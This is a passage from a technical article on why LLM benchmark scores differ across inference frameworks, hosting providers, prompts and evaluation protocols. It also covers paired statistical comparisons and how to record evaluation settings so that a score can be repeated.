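Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues published a larger comparison of smaller models, *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, in August 2026. They ran three models in five frameworks on six benchmarks, each with four sets of generation settings, which produced about 7.2 million outputs per model. The frameworks were Transformers, its "pipeline" wrapper, the LangChain toolkit on top of that wrapper, vLLM and Ollama. Four of the benchmarks test factual knowledge: MMLU, closed-book TriviaQA and two versions of TruthfulQA. The other two measure social bias.

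The table gives the average difference from Transformers on the factual benchmarks, in points.

| Generation settings | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token, up to 256 tokens | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Random sampling, same settings everywhere | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Each framework's defaults, but up to 256 tokens | 9.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Each framework's defaults | 7.9 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

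By default, vLLM stops after 16 output tokens and Transformers after 20, while Ollama sets no limit. Sixteen tokens are enough for an answer letter but can cut off a sentence before it reaches the answer. Giving every framework the same limit removed most of the difference in scores between frameworks for Gemma and Qwen, but increased it for Llama. Llama's scores must therefore also depend on other defaults, such as the sampling temperature.

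Individual answers changed more than the averages suggest. Masoudian and colleagues counted how many of 16 combinations of framework and settings changed the marks on more than 5 percent of questions. On TriviaQA, where that means at least 566 questions, 14 combinations did so for Llama, 15 for Qwen and none for Gemma. On MMLU, the counts were 14, 9 and 4. Three quarters of these combinations involved random sampling, so the framework isn't responsible for all of the changes.

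Masoudian and colleagues attribute about 39 percent of the variance under default settings to the frameworks themselves, because that much remains when the model always takes the most probable token. Settings probably still explain some of this remainder. vLLM matched Transformers almost exactly for Llama and Gemma, but differed by an average of 2.5 points for Qwen across all the benchmarks' metrics. The researchers attribute this difference to rounding in vLLM's code. However, Qwen is the only one of the three models for which Transformers applies a repetition penalty by default and vLLM doesn't, and the researchers don't list the penalty among the settings they fixed for this test. When they did fix it, Qwen's average difference on factual questions fell from 1.7 to 0.7 points, even with random sampling.

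LangChain used the same weights and engine as Transformers, but their scores for Llama differed by 4.9 points on average because LangChain handled the prompt differently, not because of rounding.

### The same weights from different hosts

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which chooses the software and may compress the model. One method is quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Masoudian and colleagues cite earlier work in which 8-bit and 4-bit versions lost 2 to 8 points.

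*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a 30-problem maths contest at 11 hosts. Six hosts each had a median score of 93.3 percent. Microsoft's Azure had 80.0, and a host that serves highly compressed models had 36.7. Azure's old version of vLLM used medium reasoning effort for everyone, even when high was requested. After Microsoft updated vLLM, Azure also scored 93.3.

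Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that ran those tests, now compares each host's scores with those of its own copy of the model on tool use, hard exam questions and recall from long documents. In its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, from late 2026, ten of the 15 hosts score between 97 and 104 percent of the company's own score. Google Vertex scores 78 percent and Together AI 81. Together AI was among the best hosts in 2025, while Amazon, then one of the worst, now has the highest score. The 2025 tests were different, but readers can't assume that a host's result will last.

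Artificial Analysis found that low scores often came from hosts' limits on output length, which cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Some hosts also shortened long documents or parsed the model's tool calls incorrectly.

Smaller mismatches can be harder to spot. *DiFR* (2025) found that the outputs of five public Llama 3.1 8B services differed from those of a local copy by widely varying amounts, and notes that heavy quantisation or a harmless difference in the chat template could be the cause. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) traced one apparent difference in Mistral 7B to a missing space at the start of each output. A different output doesn't necessarily mean a lower score. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found little link across seven hosted services between how far the outputs had drifted and accuracy on GPQA, though seven services are too few to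 rule one out.

### Compared with prompts and parsers

The table ranks these effects alongside some from earlier cases. The figures come from different models and benchmarks, so the order is only approximate.

| What changed | Benchmark | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Inference program, without the hidden settings | GSM8K | Up to 0.4 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 4 | GSM8K | Up to 0.5 |
| GPUs and batch size, in BF16 | MATH500 | 0.8–1.6 (standard deviation) |
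| Each framework's default settings | Factual questions | 4–8 on average |
| Extra marker and repetition penalty | GSM8K | 10–17 |
| Character between worked examples | MMLU | 16–29 |
| Rules instead of a model as grader | SQuAD 2.0 | 10–45 |
| Chat template on or off | Natural Questions | 52–53 |

Rounding has the smallest effects in the table and matters mainly when two models score within about a point of each other or the test is very small. The 6-point drop in the DROP report is more than ten times the largest batch-size effect that Pape and colleagues measured on GSM8K, which is another reason to suspect a fault.

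Differences in evaluation code can be mistaken for effects of inference software, precision or batch size. In *GSM8K (5-shot) performance is quite different compared to running lm_eval locally*, mobicham got 76.0 for Llama 3 8B Instruct at a batch size of 1, while the leaderboard showed 68.7. The leaderboard used the same batch size but an older version of the harness, which stopped generation at a colon. ArkaAbacus, in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, blamed this stop sequence for lowering Llama 3 models' scores.

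### Making a run repeatable

An evaluator who controls the machine can make scores more repeatable by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the most probable token, and fixing the batch size, number format, GPUs and software versions. With these settings and a batch size of 1, most programs that Pape and colleagues tested gave the same GSM8K and GPQA scores in all 12 runs, but vLLM's scores varied for some models. Fixing the random seed alone isn't enough, because the seed doesn't control rounding. Prefix caching, which reuses earlier work on text that several prompts share, can also change the rounding, and most of the tested programs turn it on by default.

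Several stricter options cost time or memory:

- **Batch-invariant code** adds numbers in the same order at every batch size. It made all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' Feynman texts identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. It doesn't guarantee the same result on another type of GPU.
- **FP32** makes results nearly identical across different GPUs as well, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of outputs diverge.
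- **One reference program** for everyone removes differences between programs, but it can be slow. Transformers produced 12 tokens a second with Qwen3 30B, and SGLang produced 137.

Evaluators can also accept some randomness and average scores over several runs with random sampling, which Yuan and colleagues recommend when there is enough computing power. For the 7B DeepSeek model in BF16, going from 16 to 64 runs per AIME problem reduced the standard deviation between set-ups from 1.7 points to 0.4. Averaging doesn't correct for a wrong setting that lowers the score in every run.

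Customers of a hosting company can't control the batch size or the software. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight models label sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each at temperature 0, through a service that passes requests to different hosts. Depending on the model, 26 to 92 percent of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the models, most of the variation occurred within a single host, so choosing one host wouldn't have eliminated it. On the researchers' own hardware, the labels never changed.

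## Published comparisons between model families

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores for that model and its rivals. Readers compare the scores on each benchmark, but those scores may come from different protocols.

### Where the rivals' scores come from

The easiest way to compare a new model with its rivals is to copy the scores from the rivals' own reports, but each rival chose its own protocol. In 2023, Google reported an MMLU score of 90.0 for its closed model Gemini Ultra, compared with 86.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Stanford CRFM points out that GPT-4's score came from an ordinary 5-shot prompt, while Gemini's came from a more elaborate method with step-by-step reasoning. With an ordinary 5-shot prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7, below GPT-4's score.

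A developer can also rerun rival models under its own protocol, as Mistral's team did for Mistral 7B, so that all the models get the same questions and prompts. However, the developer has usually run its own model through the evaluation software many times and fixed any problems. It knows the rival models less well and may not notice a missing chat template or an answer format that its parser can't read. Such faults usually lower scores, so reruns tend to favour the developer's own model.

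Some tables mix copied and rerun scores, as Google's first Gemma report apparently did for TriviaQA. For Llama 3.1, Meta followed an explicit rule for choosing between the two. It reran external models, aiming for the same settings throughout but adapting parsing and tokenisation to individual models. If a developer's own published score was higher and came from "comparable or more conservative settings", Meta reported that score instead.

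Meta's rule of printing the higher of a rival's published score and Meta's own rerun favours the rivals, because Meta's models have only one score each. Suppose Meta's model scores 72, and models P and Q score 70 and 71 in Meta's reruns. P's developer published 73 and Q's published 69. Meta prints 73 for P and 71 for Q, so P moves from last place to first. If a rival's two scores differ by two points and either is equally likely to be higher, the rule adds one point on average to the rerun score.

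The rule protects rivals from a faulty rerun, but Meta chose the benchmarks and decided which settings counted as comparable. A rival that never published a score on a benchmark has only the rerun score. The scores in the row also no longer all come from one protocol, so P's lead over Q could come from a better prompt.

### Checks on developers' scores

In 2024, Stanford CRFM checked the MMLU scores developers had reported by running 25 models on all 57 subjects in HELM. Every model got the same five examples per subject, and all except the Claude models got the same prompts.

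| Model | Developer's score | HELM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.9 | 69.5 | +0.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.6 | 71.7 | +1.1 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 61.0 | 62.6 | +1.6 |
| Phi-2 | 56.7 | 58.4 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |

All eight closed models scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 open-weight models scored 0.5 points higher than reported on average, and only Mistral 7B's score differed by more than 1.8 points. Its lower score in HELM caused the only change in the order of the open-weight models, moving it from 3.4 points ahead of Phi-2 to 1.8 points behind.

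Differences in prompts and model versions could explain some of the gaps for closed models without any exaggeration by their developers. Anthropic's interface for Claude 2 rejected HELM's standard prompt layout, and Claude 3 answered in full sentences until the prompt asked for a single letter. OpenAI and Google had also tested versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders couldn't use.

The close agreement for open-weight models is probably due largely to MMLU's well-established 5-shot format. Other comparisons can show less agreement. In *Why can't I reproduce benchmark scores from papers*, a user who ran Phi, Llama and Qwen models on several benchmarks with the LM Evaluation Harness's default settings reported some scores far above the published ones and others far below.

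Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, made a similar check on diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. They had converted Qwen3.5 models into this type and wanted to compare them with four existing ones, so they reran those four under their own protocol and compared 18 scores with the published figures. The median difference was about two points. Twelve of the new scores were lower, five were higher and one was the same.

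Only three of the 18 comparisons involve question answering, all on MMLU, with differences of 0.0, 0.2 and 2.0 points. The two largest differences, 13.4 and 13.5 points, are on programming tests. On HumanEval, Dream-7B's developers had used random sampling, turned off the stop sequences and cleaned up the model's code with a separate program. On MBPP, Dream-Coder-7B's developers had used 378 problems, while Xue and colleagues used 500.

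Smaller differences still affect the paper's main comparison. With the rerun scores, dQwen3.5-9B leads the three other models of similar size on four of seven benchmarks. If Xue and colleagues had used published scores where they existed, it would have led on two. On GSM8K, it beats Dream-7B's rerun score by one question out of 1,319 but is 2.2 points below Dream-7B's published score. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, it is also below Dream-Coder-7B's published score. The paper prints both sets of scores, so readers can check this.

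A table can also mislead through its choice of benchmarks, even if every score is accurate. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reproduced DeepSeek's own score for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 looked about as capable as Anthropic and OpenAI models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own suite, which it had chosen before seeing the results, V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Both comparisons depended on who picked the tests, though neither is much evidence about reading comprehension.

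### What four releases of 2026 disclose

The table below shows how much four reports from 2026 disclose about tests of base models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters. The DeepSeek V4 details come from a copy of its model card on the site AlphaNeural. *Think Twice* (2026) is the technical report on Metis-1.6, and dQwen3.5 is a family of diffusion models from Xue and colleagues. A dash means the results table and its notes don't give the setting.

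| | Nemotron 3 Ultra | DeepSeek V4 | Metis-1.6 | dQwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks include | MMLU, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, RACE | MMLU, TriviaQA, DROP | MMLU, TriviaQA, DROP | MMLU |
| Split | Set by the harness task | – | – | All 14,042 test questions |
| Worked examples | 5, 25, 0 and 0 | 5, 5 and 1 | 5 for MMLU | 5 |
| Prompt template | Set by the harness task | – | Same for all models | Named harness task |
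| Parsing and scoring | Accuracy, with length correction on two tests | Exact match, F1 for DROP | Same for all models | Likelihood of the answer letter |
| Reasoning | Marked where used | – | – | None needed |
| Answers to each question | Not on the list of released material | – | – | – |
| Rivals' scores | Source not stated | None, only DeepSeek's older model | Rerun | Rerun, with published scores alongside |

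NVIDIA discloses the most about its software. It tested its base model with a public package of the LM Evaluation Harness, and its model card links to the exact packages and a tutorial for repeating the tests. The version matters for RACE, the only reading comprehension benchmark in the base model table, because EleutherAI fixed the harness's RACE template in May 2026, a month before NVIDIA's report. DeepSeek tested its base models with internal software, according to *DeepSeek V4*, a summary of its technical report.

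Even NVIDIA's table lists the same metric, "acc_norm", for ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, although NVIDIA almost certainly showed the models the answer options only for ARC-Challenge. Nemotron scores 97.4 on ARC-Challenge and 48.6 on OpenBookQA, and its four rivals show the same pattern. Llama 3 70B's published scores had a similar gap because Meta had apparently shown the options only for ARC-Challenge.

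NVIDIA describes how it collected Nemotron's scores but does not say where it got the scores for the four models it compares Nemotron with. One of these, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base, has nearly the same name as the older model in DeepSeek's table, though the weights may differ slightly.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek's table | NVIDIA's table |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.8 (5-shot) | 87.8 (5-shot) |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.5 (5-shot) | 63.3 (5-shot, with reasoning) |
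| HellaSwag | 86.4 (0-shot) | 89.4 (10-shot) |
| WinoGrande | 78.9 (0-shot) | 83.4 (5-shot) |

The different shot counts suggest that NVIDIA reran the model instead of copying DeepSeek's figures. Using DeepSeek's own WinoGrande score in NVIDIA's table would lower the result for DeepSeek's model by 4.5 points.

Many older reading comprehension benchmarks no longer appear in these comparisons. Meta still reported SQuAD, QuAC, BoolQ and DROP for Llama 3.1 in 2024. NVIDIA's base model table omits all four, as well as CoQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. It still includes RACE, but the five models' scores are within 1.4 points of each other. DeepSeek V4 and Metis-1.6 still have scores for TriviaQA and DROP. DeepSeek's table lists TriviaQA under world knowledge but doesn't specify whether the test was closed-book.

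### Why one harness isn't enough

Metis-1.6's developers tested all the base models in one harness with identical prompts and scoring rules. Even so, there can be an interaction, where the same prompt helps one model more than another. The score of model m under protocol p can be written as

$$S_{mp}=\mu+a_m+b_p+c_{mp}$$

where μ is the overall average, a is the model's general ability, b is the effect of the protocol on all models, and c is the interaction. If models A and B use the same protocol, the difference between them is

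$$S_{Ap}-S_{Bp}=(a_A-a_B)+(c_{Ap}-c_{Bp})$$

The protocol's general effect cancels out, but the interaction remains.

In one example from MBPP, Xue and colleagues replaced the harness's own markers around the code with ordinary code formatting and changed nothing else.

| Model | Standard markers | Ordinary formatting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| dQwen3.5-2B | 34.2 | 34.4 | +0.2 |
| dQwen3-1.7B | 30.4 | 35.4 | +5.0 |
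| LLaDA-8B | 40.6 | 39.2 | −1.4 |

dQwen3.5-2B goes from 3.8 points ahead of dQwen3-1.7B to 1.0 behind. Xue and colleagues describe the overall picture as broadly unchanged, but they also cite dQwen3.5-2B's lead on MBPP as evidence for its architecture. With 500 problems, chance could explain part of the change.

Training can also affect how models compare in a given test format. NVIDIA made new practice questions for Nemotron from the training sets of public benchmarks, copying their structure and answer format. In a test on a related model, this kind of data raised GPQA accuracy from 30.8 to 41.9 percent. Some of that gain may come from new knowledge, but a model that has practised a format will also have an advantage over one that hasn't when both are tested in it.

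Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, recommend two ways to handle this. An evaluator can fix one harness and present the ranking as valid only for that harness, or test every model in several harnesses and report how much each part contributes to the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(c)$$

For the two dQwen models above, the variance of the four scores is 3.62. The models account for 0.49 of this, the formatting for 1.69 and the interaction for 1.44. Zhang and colleagues developed the method for agents, but it works for any benchmark. They use "harness" to mean the software that manages the model's tools and memory, and they argue that it often matters more than the model on long tasks. They exclude short tasks from this claim, and most question answering would count as short.

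### Comparing answers question by question

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairs of results. The median share of questions that only one of the two models got right was about five times the median difference in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

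A paired comparison uses these question-by-question results. If A alone is right on a share u of the questions and B alone on a share v, A's lead is u − v. As when one model takes the test twice, only the questions with different marks count, and the standard error of the lead is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{u+v-(u-v)^2}{n}}$$

where n is the number of questions. The less the models disagree, the smaller the error. If they disagree as often as two unrelated models with the same accuracies would, pairing makes no difference.

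Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed to show that two models are practically equal. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small test may miss one. Singh instead chooses a margin in advance and tests whether the difference is smaller than that. If the models disagree on a share d of the questions and the margin is m, the test needs about

$$n\approx\frac{6.18\,d}{m^2}$$

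questions for an 80 percent chance of success when the models are truly equal. For compressed models on MMLU, d was typically 0.14, so a margin of two points requires 2,164 questions. Treating the two runs as separate samples would require 7,727. Models from different families probably disagree more than a model and its compressed copy, so they would need more questions.

A paired comparison requires both models' answers to the same questions, and most release tables don't include those answers. It also doesn't account for the fact that protocols can affect the two models differently, because the question-by-question results come from one protocol at a time.

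### Deciding whether a three-point lead is real

Suppose a developer has to choose between models A and B for answering yes-or-no questions about documents. On BoolQ's 3,270 validation questions, A scores 83 percent and B scores 80. Treated as separate samples, the scores give a standard error of 0.96 points for the difference. The saved answers show that A alone was right on 9 percent of the questions and B alone on 6 percent, so the paired standard error is

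$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15-0.03^2}{3270}}\approx 0.0068$$

or 0.68 points. The 95 percent interval for A's lead is therefore about 1.6 to 4.4 points, and chance in the selection of questions is an unlikely explanation.

This holds only for the protocol used in the test. The developer now runs both models, and a third model C, under four more reasonable protocols. All the scores are invented.

| Protocol | A | B | C | A's lead over B | A's lead over C |
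|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 78.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 74.0 | 69.9 | 70.4 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 76.9 | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 78.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

A's score varies by 9 points, but the choice depends on how much its lead varies. The standard error of the average lead comes from the formula for several templates, except that σ is now the standard deviation of the lead and the paired error replaces the ordinary one. A leads B by 2.0 points on average, with a σ of 1.9 and a standard error of 1.1. The interval runs from about −0.2 to 4.2, so the order is uncertain. Five protocols are too few to estimate σ well, so the true interval is wider. A leads C by 2.9 points on average. With a σ of 0.6 and the same paired error, the standard error is 0.7 and the interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. The developer can therefore be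 fairly confident that A is better than C, although a release table that used only protocol 1 would show B and C as equal.

A's average lead matters less if the product will use protocol 4. B scores slightly higher under that protocol, though the difference could be due to chance.

Comparisons are much less reliable when scores are copied from other reports. If B's score came from a report that used protocol 1 and A's from one that used protocol 3, B would appear to be 6.0 points ahead. With the protocols swapped, A would appear to be 13.1 points ahead. In the rescoring by Xue and colleagues, two scores for one model typically differed by about two points, so a three-point gap between copied scores is weak evidence that one model is better. The evidence is stronger if both models' answers to the same questions are available and the same model leads under several reasonable protocols.

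### Recording how to repeat a score

Another team can't repeat a score from just the benchmark's name and the number of shots. The table lists the minimum details to record, with example values from an invented test on SQuAD 2.0.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version of the weights, base or instruct, number format |
| Questions | Development set, all 11,873 questions, with their IDs |
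| Prompt | Full text, including any system prompt and chat template, and the five worked examples in order |
| Supplied text | The dataset's paragraph, with no retrieval |
| Generation | Temperature 0, reasoning off, 64-token limit, stop at a line break |
| Scoring | Parsing and normalisation rules, "unanswerable" counted as abstaining, exact match averaged over all questions |
| Software | Versions of the harness, task and inference program, hardware and batch size |
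| Origin | Who ran the test and when, or the source of a copied score |
| Outputs | The prompt, raw output and mark for every question |

If a model grades the answers, the record also needs the grader's version and prompt. Retrieval adds the document collection and the passages retrieved.

As in the DROP case, saved outputs let others check the scoring without running the model again. In a test by Singh, changing only the rule for extracting answers raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. Meta released data from its Llama 3.1 evaluations, but this is far from standard practice. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original and found none with outputs for every task the claim relied on.

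Most public records lack at least one basic setting. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting from a short list. For ordinary tests, the list contains only the temperature and output limit. The figure overstates the problem for likelihood scoring, which needs neither setting, but a record with both could still lack the prompt. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with scores from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the developers' records had none of these settings, while the outside evaluators' records had 16.6 percent of them on average.

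Every Eval Ever, the shared record format from Batzner and colleagues, has fields for most of the items in the table and an optional file for the outputs. It includes programs that convert results from HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect AI, so evaluators don't have to fill in the fields by hand. By May 2026 its database had more than 200,000 results. The format accepts incomplete records so it can include older scores, but many fields are empty. On average across 31 source formats, only 23 percent of records give the temperature and 27 percent name the service that ran the model.

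Batzner and colleagues also used the format to compare HELM's published results with their own reruns of three models on 14 benchmarks. On one benchmark, the same recipe selected different questions because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. On another, HELM's saved outputs for a Pythia model were empty, while the rerun produced text. The records revealed both problems, but they can't always show the cause when software details are missing.

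Other projects build on these records or collect similar ones. OpenEval stores results by question, along with the models' responses. Evaluation Cards, from Reuel and colleagues, shows which settings are missing and where scores from different organisations differ. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to put a score on a model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record.
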